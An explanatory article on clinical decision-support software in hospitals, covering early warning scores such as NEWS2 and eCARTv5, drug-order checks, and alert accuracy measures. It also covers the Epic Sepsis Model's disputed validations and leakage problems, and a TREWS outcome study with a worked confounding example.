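# AI that warns of patient deterioration and medication errors, with clinicians making the decisions

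## How hospitals detect decline and drug errors, and how software advises them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a nurse, doctor or pharmacist information or advice about a particular patient, as a number or a message, and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it partly to address two problems: patients on ordinary wards get worse without anyone noticing in time, and patients receive the wrong drug or dose. Some of these programs apply rules written by a committee of clinicians. Others use machine learning to find which combinations of measurements tended to come before problems in past patients' records. Both kinds add warnings to work that staff were already doing, and the value of those warnings depends a good deal on how that work is done.

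### Decline on the ward, and who comes

Deterioration means a hospital patient's decline towards death, cardiac arrest or emergency transfer to intensive care. It happens to 3% to 9% of hospital patients, according to Zamò, Fonda and colleagues (2025) in *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?*; cardiac arrest is rarer, at 1 to 6 per 1,000 admissions. An infection, a bleed or a failing heart leaves the organs short of oxygen, and for a while the body compensates: breathing speeds up and the heart pumps harder. A nurse can detect these changes by measuring breathing rate and pulse. The first signs appear minutes to 8 hours before the critical event, according to *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*.

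How much warning patients give before they deteriorate is less settled than some of the literature implies. *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* describes decline on the ward as "rarely abrupt", and Zamò and colleagues cite a finding that 59% of arrest patients had at least one abnormal vital sign between one and four hours beforehand. But only 13% had a severely abnormal one. *Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Gonem, Draicchio and colleagues, 2024) describes a review in which three doctors read the observations that preceded 374 arrests at two Nottingham hospitals. They judged that 126 of the patients, about a third, had shown signs in the previous 24 hours that called for urgent assessment. The other arrests arose suddenly, some from disturbed heart rhythms. These findings can all be true, since a slightly fast pulse is abnormal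 without being a reason to fetch a doctor, and arrest is only one of the ways a patient deteriorates. But the Nottingham result is sobering for arrest prevention, because in two-thirds of the cases the charted vital signs held little for a person or a program to act on. If anything, the reviewers were likely to see warnings that were not obvious at the time, because they knew how each case ended.

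Even when a patient shows signs of decline, staff can miss them because nobody is measuring. In Nottingham, the median gap between two sets of observations was nearly four hours, and the last set was taken a median of 112 minutes before the arrest. Staff may also notice a change but hesitate to call for help. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research on nurses' decisions to call, then reports interviews with six nurses in Ontario. Nurses in the earlier studies described changes too subtle to justify over the phone, unclear rules about when to call, fear of being reprimanded for an unnecessary call, and a belief that they had to go through the patient's own doctor first.

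The rapid response team they hesitate to call is made up of critical care staff who come to ward patients who may be deteriorating. In the European studies, almost every team had a doctor and a nurse. The teams that researchers timed typically arrived within about five minutes and stayed for about half an hour. Teams support the patient's breathing, give oxygen, fluids and drugs, run tests and, if necessary, attempt resuscitation. Calling the team and moving the patient to intensive care are both forms of escalation, which means a step up in care.

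Many hospitals let staff call a rapid response team simply because they are worried about a patient. *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality among patients*, a study of 3,841 patients whom a team saw and then sent to intensive care or a step-down unit, found that staff worry was among the reasons for 64% of calls and the only reason for 22%. So nurses already do a fair amount of the detection that software is supposed to improve. *Guidelines on Recognizing and Responding to Clinical Deterioration Outside the ICU* (Honarmand, Sebat and Wax, 2024) summarises the Society of Critical Care Medicine's guideline, which strongly recommends hospital-wide teams with explicit calling criteria, based on evidence of moderate certainty. The guideline also suggests that hospitals include the concerns of patients and families in their warning systems. Whether the teams reduce deaths is still debated.

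### A score that a nurse can add up

An early warning score, computed by hand or by software, estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate soon. The standard one in England is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) defines it as a sum of points for six measurements, with two more points if the patient needs extra oxygen. A measurement within its healthy range scores zero, and values further from that range score up to three points. Here is an invented patient, a woman on the second day of treatment for pneumonia.

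| Measurement | Her value | Range that scores 0 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 22 | 12–20 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 96% or more | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 108 | 111–219 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 96 | 51–90 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert, no new confusion | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.3 | 36.1–38.0 | 1 |
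| **Total** | | | **6** |

None of her values would be alarming alone, which is why their scores are added up. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets out a response for each range of total scores. A total of 1 to 4 calls for observations at least every four to six hours and an assessment by a registered nurse. At 5 or more, the nurse immediately informs the medical team, requests an urgent assessment and repeats the observations at least hourly. At 7 or more, the patient should have an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and usually a move to an area with closer monitoring. A single measurement that scores 3, such as new confusion, prompts an urgent review by a doctor whatever the total.

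Suppose the nurse now gives the woman oxygen and her saturation rises to 97%. She loses one point for saturation and gains two for the oxygen, bringing her total to 7. Two hours later she needs twice the flow of oxygen to stay at 97%. She is plainly worse, but her score is still 7 because the chart records only whether she is receiving extra oxygen, not how much. The College's web page, *The National Early Warning Score*, warned about this gap for patients with COVID-19 and told staff to call a senior decision-maker for any increase in oxygen. In Nottingham, NEWS2 stayed below its triggers in 20 of the 126 cases that needed urgent assessment, and a new or rising need for oxygen was the main abnormality in half of those.

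In the same study, NEWS2 reached a trigger in the other 106 cases, but no urgent assessment followed in 17 of them.

The Royal College of Physicians says the score supports clinical judgement and does not replace it. A clinician's concern about a patient always overrides a low score, and staff who decide not to act on a high score should record their reasons. The score does not apply to children under 16 or pregnant women, and it can mislead in patients with spinal cord injuries. A clinician has to choose a different oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease makes a lower saturation the right target. The weights came from earlier scores, and the College's working group adjusted them based on clinical opinion.

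Many studies have since confirmed that NEWS and NEWS2 rank patients by risk reasonably well, but far fewer have tested whether using them helps patients. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found 20 such studies, of which 17 compared outcomes before and after a hospital introduced the score, without a control group. Across eleven pooled studies, the odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower with the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty. The result is encouraging, but hospitals that introduce a score tend to train staff and reorganise their response at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from that of the score.

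### A score that software learns from records

A learned model replaces the committee's points with weights that a program fits to past cases. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe a recent example that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. They fitted gradient-boosted trees to 901,491 admissions, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

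The software uses 97 items from the electronic record, including vital signs, blood tests, age, the time of day, nurses' documentation and trends in some of these. The highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours and the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving are among the most influential, so doubling the pneumonia patient's oxygen, which left NEWS2 unchanged, could raise this score. The software forecasts death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care within the next 24 hours, a period called the prediction window. It recalculates the score whenever staff enter a new observation, which happened a median of 74 times per admission when the researchers ran it live. The score ranges from 0 to 100, and somebody has to choose the threshold for an alert. Churpek and colleagues used 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk.

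A frequently updated score can still rely on old measurements. If nobody has taken the patient's pulse since two o'clock, the four o'clock score uses the two o'clock pulse.

### A drug order from prescription to patient

Drug errors can happen at several steps. A doctor or another qualified prescriber writes the order, the pharmacy checks it and dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. Suppose the pneumonia patient weighs 70 kg and her doctor orders gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing if too much builds up. At 5 mg per kilogram once a day, the right dose is 350 mg.

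When prescribing, a doctor can pick the wrong line from a drop-down list, overlook an allergy, or rely on a kidney test that is three days out of date. In the pharmacy, someone can take a vial of the wrong strength, or a drug with a similar name, from the shelf. On the ward, a nurse can give the right syringe to the wrong patient, inject it too fast, or give the next dose before the laboratory has reported how much of the last one is still in the blood. A pharmacist or nurse may still catch the doctor's mistake, but nobody checks after the nurse at the bedside. Scanning barcodes on the patient's wristband and on the drug gives some protection against bedside errors. If an error could have harmed the patient but did not, hospitals call it a near miss.

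Conventional software checks the order with fixed rules when the doctor signs it. It checks the patient's allergy list for gentamicin and related drugs. It divides the dose by the patient's weight and compares the result with a limit. It also compares the latest kidney test with a cut-off and searches the patient's other current orders for duplicates and drugs that interact badly with this one. The software shows a warning if any check fails.

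Such a check can fail when the entries it compares are wrong. If someone typed the woman's weight in pounds into the field for kilograms, the record shows 154 kg and the calculated dose comes out as 770 mg, more than twice what she should have. The software divides 770 by 154, gets 5 mg per kilogram, and raises no alert. A separate cap on the total dose might catch the mistake, if someone had written one. Fixed rules are also poor at catching orders that are normal in themselves but wrong for the patient, such as a standard dose of a diabetes drug for someone without diabetes. Some newer systems look for these errors by comparing each order with past prescriptions. Fixed rules can also produce unnecessary warnings. A warning about two interacting drugs appears for every patient on that pair, including those whose doctor chose it deliberately and arranged the blood tests. The doctor then dismisses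 the warning. A clinician's decision to dismiss or act against an alert is called an override, and it may be a mistake or good medicine.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

The same measures apply to deterioration scores and drug alerts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Staff experience this measure directly because they encounter the tool only when it alerts.

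Take 1,000 ward patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate, and a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Both figures sound good.

- Of the 20 who will deteriorate, the tool flags 0.80 × 20 = 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 980 who will not, it flags 0.10 × 980 = 98.
- The positive predictive value is 16 ÷ (16 + 98), or 14%.

Staff therefore assess about seven patients for each one who is deteriorating. This is mostly because there are 49 times as many stable patients as deteriorating ones, so a small error rate among the stable patients produces most of the alerts. On a sicker ward, where 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, the same tool would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts would be right. A buyer can learn little from a vendor's figure for positive predictive value without knowing how common the problem was where the vendor measured it.

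Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of this table shows the tool above, and the other two rows show invented but plausible results for the same tool at other thresholds.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed patients | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 8% |
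| Original | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Higher | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 8 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold finds two more patients but causes 98 more false alarms. Statistics alone can't determine whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on the burden of each assessment and what else the nurse would have done with the time. The Royal College of Physicians faced the same choice with NEWS. It reasoned that too sensitive a score would overwhelm hospitals, while too insensitive a score would lead them to miss the chance to intervene early.

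Real figures look worse than the invented ones. In old records from 21 hospitals, the learned model eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 52% and a positive predictive value of 9% at a threshold of 93, and 39% and 14% at 97. NEWS at 5 or more had nearly the same sensitivity as eCARTv5 at 93, 50%, but only 5% of its positive scores were correct. eCARTv5 was a real improvement, with about 11 positive scores per correct one instead of 18. Churpek and colleagues treated every recalculated score as a separate prediction, so these are shares of scores, and counting patients would give different results. The gain in warning time was smaller. At the moderate thresholds, the median was 17 hours for NEWS and 16 for eCARTv5; at the high thresholds, it was three hours for NEWS and five for eCARTv5.

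Researchers usually summarise a model's performance across all possible thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. eCARTv5 scored 0.834 against 0.766 for NEWS. Its score ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across the three health systems that supplied the test data, and the lowest came from a system where staff seem to have recorded breathing rates less often. The AUROC is useful for comparing two models on the same patients, but it does not depend on how common the outcome is, so a model with an excellent AUROC can still produce too many false alarms for a ward to handle.

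### From a score to a patient who is better off

A correct score helps a patient only if every step after it succeeds. Once the software calculates the score, it has to reach someone who notices it, judges whether it is right for this patient, and acts differently or sooner than they otherwise would have. That action then has to improve the outcome. If the pneumonia patient's score rises at 3 a.m. on a screen that nobody opens until 7, even an accurate model cannot help for those four hours.

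Hospitals deliver warnings in three main ways. A passive display shows a risk score on a screen, such as in a coloured column in the patient list, without interrupting anyone or requiring a response. An interruptive alert, commonly used for drug warnings, stops the user's work until they answer it. The third method sends a message to a response team or a nurse assigned to watch for such messages, who then reads the patient's record and contacts the ward. Hospitals often combine these methods. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed one system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that paired a quiet flag for the doctor with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and another that used a shared screen in the emergency department.

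A passive display is easy to ignore. Interruptive alerts get seen, but when only 14% are correct, nurses learn that the next one is probably wrong. This leads to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many useless ones. A dedicated team can protect ward staff from most false alarms, but the hospital has to pay for it and staff it at night. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. This can also happen when there is no alert, because a low score can reassure someone who ought to be worried. Gonem and colleagues suspected this had happened in Nottingham, where patients were urgently assessed in 84% of the cases where NEWS2 had triggered and 65% of those where it had not, although all of them needed it. They could not prove that the low score was the reason.

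COMPOSER, one of the sepsis systems in the review by Taj and colleagues, sent nurses an advisory that they had to acknowledge, at a rate of only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when nurses answered that they would notify the doctor immediately. This suggests that the benefit of an alert can depend on the nurse's response, but nurses may have answered that way for the patients who were most obviously ill, so the finding does not prove that the answer made the difference.

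Accuracy on old records cannot show that a tool helps patients. In such a test, researchers run the model on the files of people who have already gone home or died. No clinician saw the score, as Taj and colleagues point out, so nobody's care changed. The test shows that the records contained a signal, but not whether anyone would have acted on it.

A model's predictions may partly reflect what clinicians already know. Churpek and colleagues note that doctors tend to order certain blood tests, such as lactate, only for patients who are already getting worse. A model trained on such records can learn that the mere presence of the test predicts trouble. This improves its measured accuracy, but the doctor who ordered the test already knew the patient was getting worse. Transfer to intensive care, which is half of the outcome that eCARTv5 predicts, is also a clinician's decision. A high score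 can therefore be correct without giving ward staff new information, and AUROC does not measure whether a prediction adds to what they already know.

Few studies have tested deterioration tools in live care. In *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, Mann, Good and colleagues (2021) found 46 studies of these tools published up to mid-2020, of which 37 used only past data and one was a randomised trial. They saw no reproducible link between deploying the tools and better outcomes. Five years on, Taj and colleagues found nine studies, each with a comparison group, of AI systems that had advised clinicians during live care in general adult medicine. Care generally improved, for instance with earlier antibiotics, but three of the four reports of fewer deaths came from non-randomised studies. Only one of the nine studies concerned general deterioration on the ward.

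## The Epic Sepsis Model: a widely used alert that missed most cases

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The pneumonia patient would have it if the infection in her lungs led to kidney failure or a collapse in blood pressure. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis a year in the United States, and of a 4% rise in mortality with each hour that treatment is late. But no single test detects sepsis, its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, and experts still disagree about the definition. A program that identified septic patients a few hours before their doctors did would therefore be useful.

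In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the electronic record that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use, released a model to predict sepsis. Epic fitted it to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model used penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each item from the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk of sepsis. Epic used the same weights at every hospital and kept them small with a penalty during fitting, so that they wouldn't follow chance patterns in the old data.

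The Epic Sepsis Model came as part of Epic's record system, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but hospitals lacked an adequate external validation, which is a test on patients from sites whose data were not used to develop the model.

### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran that test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, and checked whether the patient went on to meet formal criteria for sepsis. They published the number of septic patients, stays with an alert and missed cases. The other figures in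 this table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| **Total** | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients with sepsis above those without, was 0.63. Hospital Pharmacy Europe misread that figure as the share of sepsis cases the model identified (its sensitivity), which was 33%.

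Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 were not already getting antibiotics on time. They were the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped, and there was one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch more cases, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported the same trade-off in a later comparison with simple bedside scores. At its highest thresholds, Epic's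 model was more accurate than those scores, but it missed a larger share of true cases and gave its warnings later. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, which is a fair point but leaves out the work of assessing everyone else the model flagged.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its figures differed so much from Michigan's because it defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model fitted to those labels learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The labels leave out the cases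 clinicians overlooked, where a warning would be most useful.

### How an alert can follow the doctor's suspicion

The inputs had a related problem, because antibiotics were among them. Suppose the pneumonia patient gets worse overnight.

1. At 2:00 her doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, and starts antibiotics.
2. The antibiotics appear in her electronic record.
3. At 2:15 the software recalculates her score. In the old records, patients on antibiotics had sepsis more often than other patients, so the drug adds to her score, which passes 6. An alert appears.
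4. At 3:00 a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she now meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

A researcher who compares the alert with the 3:00 result will count it as a correct warning, given 45 minutes early, even though the doctor received it 15 minutes after starting treatment. This is called leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs through the doctor's actions.

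Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on such late scores. They evaluated the model on 77,582 stays (3,766 with sepsis) at the same Michigan hospital between 2018 and 2020, using three progressively earlier cut-offs. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the sign that a clinician had recognised the problem.

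| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's high AUROC of 0.87 partly reflects its flagging of patients who were already septic. When only scores from before clinicians acted were counted, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had placed one of the orders before the criteria were met.

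The researchers also ran the analysis with only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, and the AUROC was hardly better, at 0.55. This version leaves out the lactate test, which is not treatment. A doctor might order the test routinely, and an alert that arrived afterwards could still speed up the antibiotics.

A more serious complication is that an earlier cut-off gives the model less data. The median septic patient had 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell at the earlier cut-off, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So leakage probably explains only part of the drop, and the rest reflects how hard sepsis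 is to predict early. Even without those orders, the simple model did almost as well as Epic's at the later cut-off and slightly better at the earlier one.

Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published benefits for patients. Even a weak predictor could help patients if its alerts make staff look again at someone they had stopped worrying about. But the evidence is thin. Dutta and colleagues knew of one study suggesting better outcomes with this model, a before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues (2023) in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44%. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and hospitals running a sepsis campaign tend to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate among those diagnosed even if no one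 is saved. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the model.

### New patients, and records that the alert has changed

A model can also get worse after a hospital has tested it, because the patients, treatments or record-keeping change. This is called performance drift. COVID-19 abruptly changed which patients hospitals treated. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

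The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the surge in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients, and a working model should flag more of them. But COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, as bacterial sepsis does, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so even a correct alert could lead staff to the wrong treatment. Either way, nurses had more alerts to answer. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that a hospital using such software has to be able to assess it quickly and turn it off.

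Checking a model for drift is difficult because a working alert changes the records that researchers use to judge it. Suppose 50 patients are going to develop sepsis. The software flags 100 patients, including 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and 40% of its alerts are right. Staff respond with early antibiotics, and in 10 of the 40 the infection clears before any organ fails. The records now contain 40 cases of sepsis, 30 of them flagged. Sensitivity appears to have fallen to 75%, and the share of correct alerts to 30%, only because treatment prompted by the alerts prevented 10 cases. If the hospital then retrained the model on those records, those 10 patients would count as never having been in danger.

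The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers now use, a patient has sepsis if organs are failing and staff suspect an infection. Researchers infer that suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, researchers may count the patient as a sepsis case and the alert as correct.

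The first model probably didn't look bad at Michigan because it was preventing sepsis. Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 validation left out the stays in which alerts could have reached staff, and its results were similar to theirs. The cleanest way to avoid this problem is to run a model silently, calculating scores that nobody sees, before switching it on. A hospital can't easily do this once staff depend on the alerts.

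### The rebuilt model

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and released it in the second half of 2022. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, as eCARTv5 does, and defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. Epic said Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* called "a major shift".

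Independent results took a few years to arrive. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) tested the new version in one emergency department and found an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the old one. Then came a much larger test, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, with 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 study that found the first version so poor, so nobody can suspect the group of going easy on Epic. Both versions scored the same patients:

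| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Alerts that are right, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new model's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the patients it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the health system. The first model's failure is poor evidence that software cannot predict sepsis from hospital records, because the new model, with better labels and a more flexible method, detected signal that the first one had missed.

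The new figures are less reassuring than they look, however. The second version cannot give a reliable score in the first hour until the laboratory has reported a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed would lower a sensitivity of 60% to 42%.

A high AUROC can also partly reflect which patients are in the sample. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model, without showing clinicians its alerts, on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.89, but two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those had sepsis, so they were easy to rank as low risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. In that group, a threshold of 18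 would have caught 69% of sepsis cases and flagged 36% of patients. About one in five of the flagged patients had sepsis.

At Mass General Brigham, the model also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed scores from after clinicians had acted. Excluding scores after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made little or no difference. Excluding those after the first lactate test lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop may reflect some leakage, although the comparison may also have involved sicker patients.

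Researchers usually judge these models by each patient's highest score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that this overstates the models' accuracy. In a silent test on 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. But this method left out earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis, and most patients without sepsis went home within hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When the researchers instead tested whether each hour's score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

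Other teams that evaluated individual scores got better results, between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis in the next 4 to 12 hours. The method may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the fact that most sepsis appears early did not raise the model's result. Their hospitals also had not trained the model locally.

There is no settled way to deal with the false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a set period after the first, such as eight hours, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because an early false alarm had often silenced a later, correct one.

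An alert can come before a patient meets the definition of sepsis but after a doctor would have wanted to start treatment. At a low threshold, the median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the definition was met. However, the survey used only eight cases, and the clinicians knew it was about sepsis.

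### Testing in the hospital that will use it

The case for local testing is strong. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests of Epic's tools and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, below what Epic had reported. Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. That is true, but in August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

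An average would be of limited use to a particular hospital because performance varied so much between sites. In the four-system comparison, the first version ranged from poor to quite good. One health system needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases with the second version and another needed 37, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied a neighbour's threshold could miss many sepsis cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Both versions tended to do worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more complicated patients, and these hospitals often have the most reason to want such a tool.

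The case for local *training* is weaker than Epic's recommendation implies. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested only locally tuned copies and say they cannot judge the untuned model. The untuned copy that Tuttle and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.86 by the usual method, in the middle of the range for the tuned copies. None of these studies ran tuned and untuned copies on the same patients, which a fair comparison would require.

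A hospital can use a silent local test to learn how many alerts to expect, how many will be right, and whether they come before its doctors act. Neither this test nor one on old records can show whether patients will do better. The four-system study did not measure whether patients did better either, although staff were receiving the alerts. Researchers studying TREWS, a rival sepsis alert, followed patients after hospitals had switched it on and compared their outcomes.

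## TREWS and a Korean cardiac-arrest alert: comparing answered alerts with unanswered ones

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. Like Epic's model, it uses machine learning to score patients from their electronic records. A clinician has to open each alert, judge whether the patient has sepsis, and confirm or dismiss the alert.

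At one 285-bed community hospital, TREWS replaced a cruder alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 clinicians there. It describes the old alert as a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for a failing organ. The pneumonia patient's temperature, pulse and breathing rate each meet an inflammation criterion, so a single abnormal organ test would have triggered the old alert.

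Clinicians have to answer TREWS alerts, so researchers can see who responded to each one and when. Adams and colleagues (2022) used these answers to study 590,736 patients the software monitored at five hospitals in the Baltimore and Washington region between 2018 and 2020. They analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. This avoids crediting the software for alerts that came after treatment. According to TechNewsLit, clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of these alerts within three hours and did not confirm nearly 2,700 others in that time.

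Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours died less often than those whose alerts were not confirmed in that time. Taj and colleagues report in their review that, after adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. Those figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

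Every patient in this analysis had an alert. The study compared patients whose alerts were answered promptly with those whose alerts were answered late or not at all. Clinicians determined which patients got a prompt answer, so the groups were not randomized.

### How an alert that does nothing can appear to save lives

Suppose that confirming an alert makes no difference to survival, and that a hospital has 1,000 septic patients with alerts. Of these, 600 were previously healthy and have an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other 400 have several long-term illnesses, which make sepsis harder to recognise and survive, and 25% of them die. Doctors confirm 70% of the alerts for the first group within three hours, but only 50% for the second.

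| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious infection | 420 patients, 42 deaths (10%) | 180 patients, 18 deaths (10%) |
| Several other illnesses | 200 patients, 50 deaths (25%) | 200 patients, 50 deaths (25%) |
| **All** | **620 patients, 92 deaths (14.8%)** | **380 patients, 68 deaths (17.9%)** |

The death rate is 17% lower among patients whose alerts were answered promptly, close to the TREWS result, even though answering promptly saved nobody. The rate is lower because patients with good prospects make up a larger share of that group.

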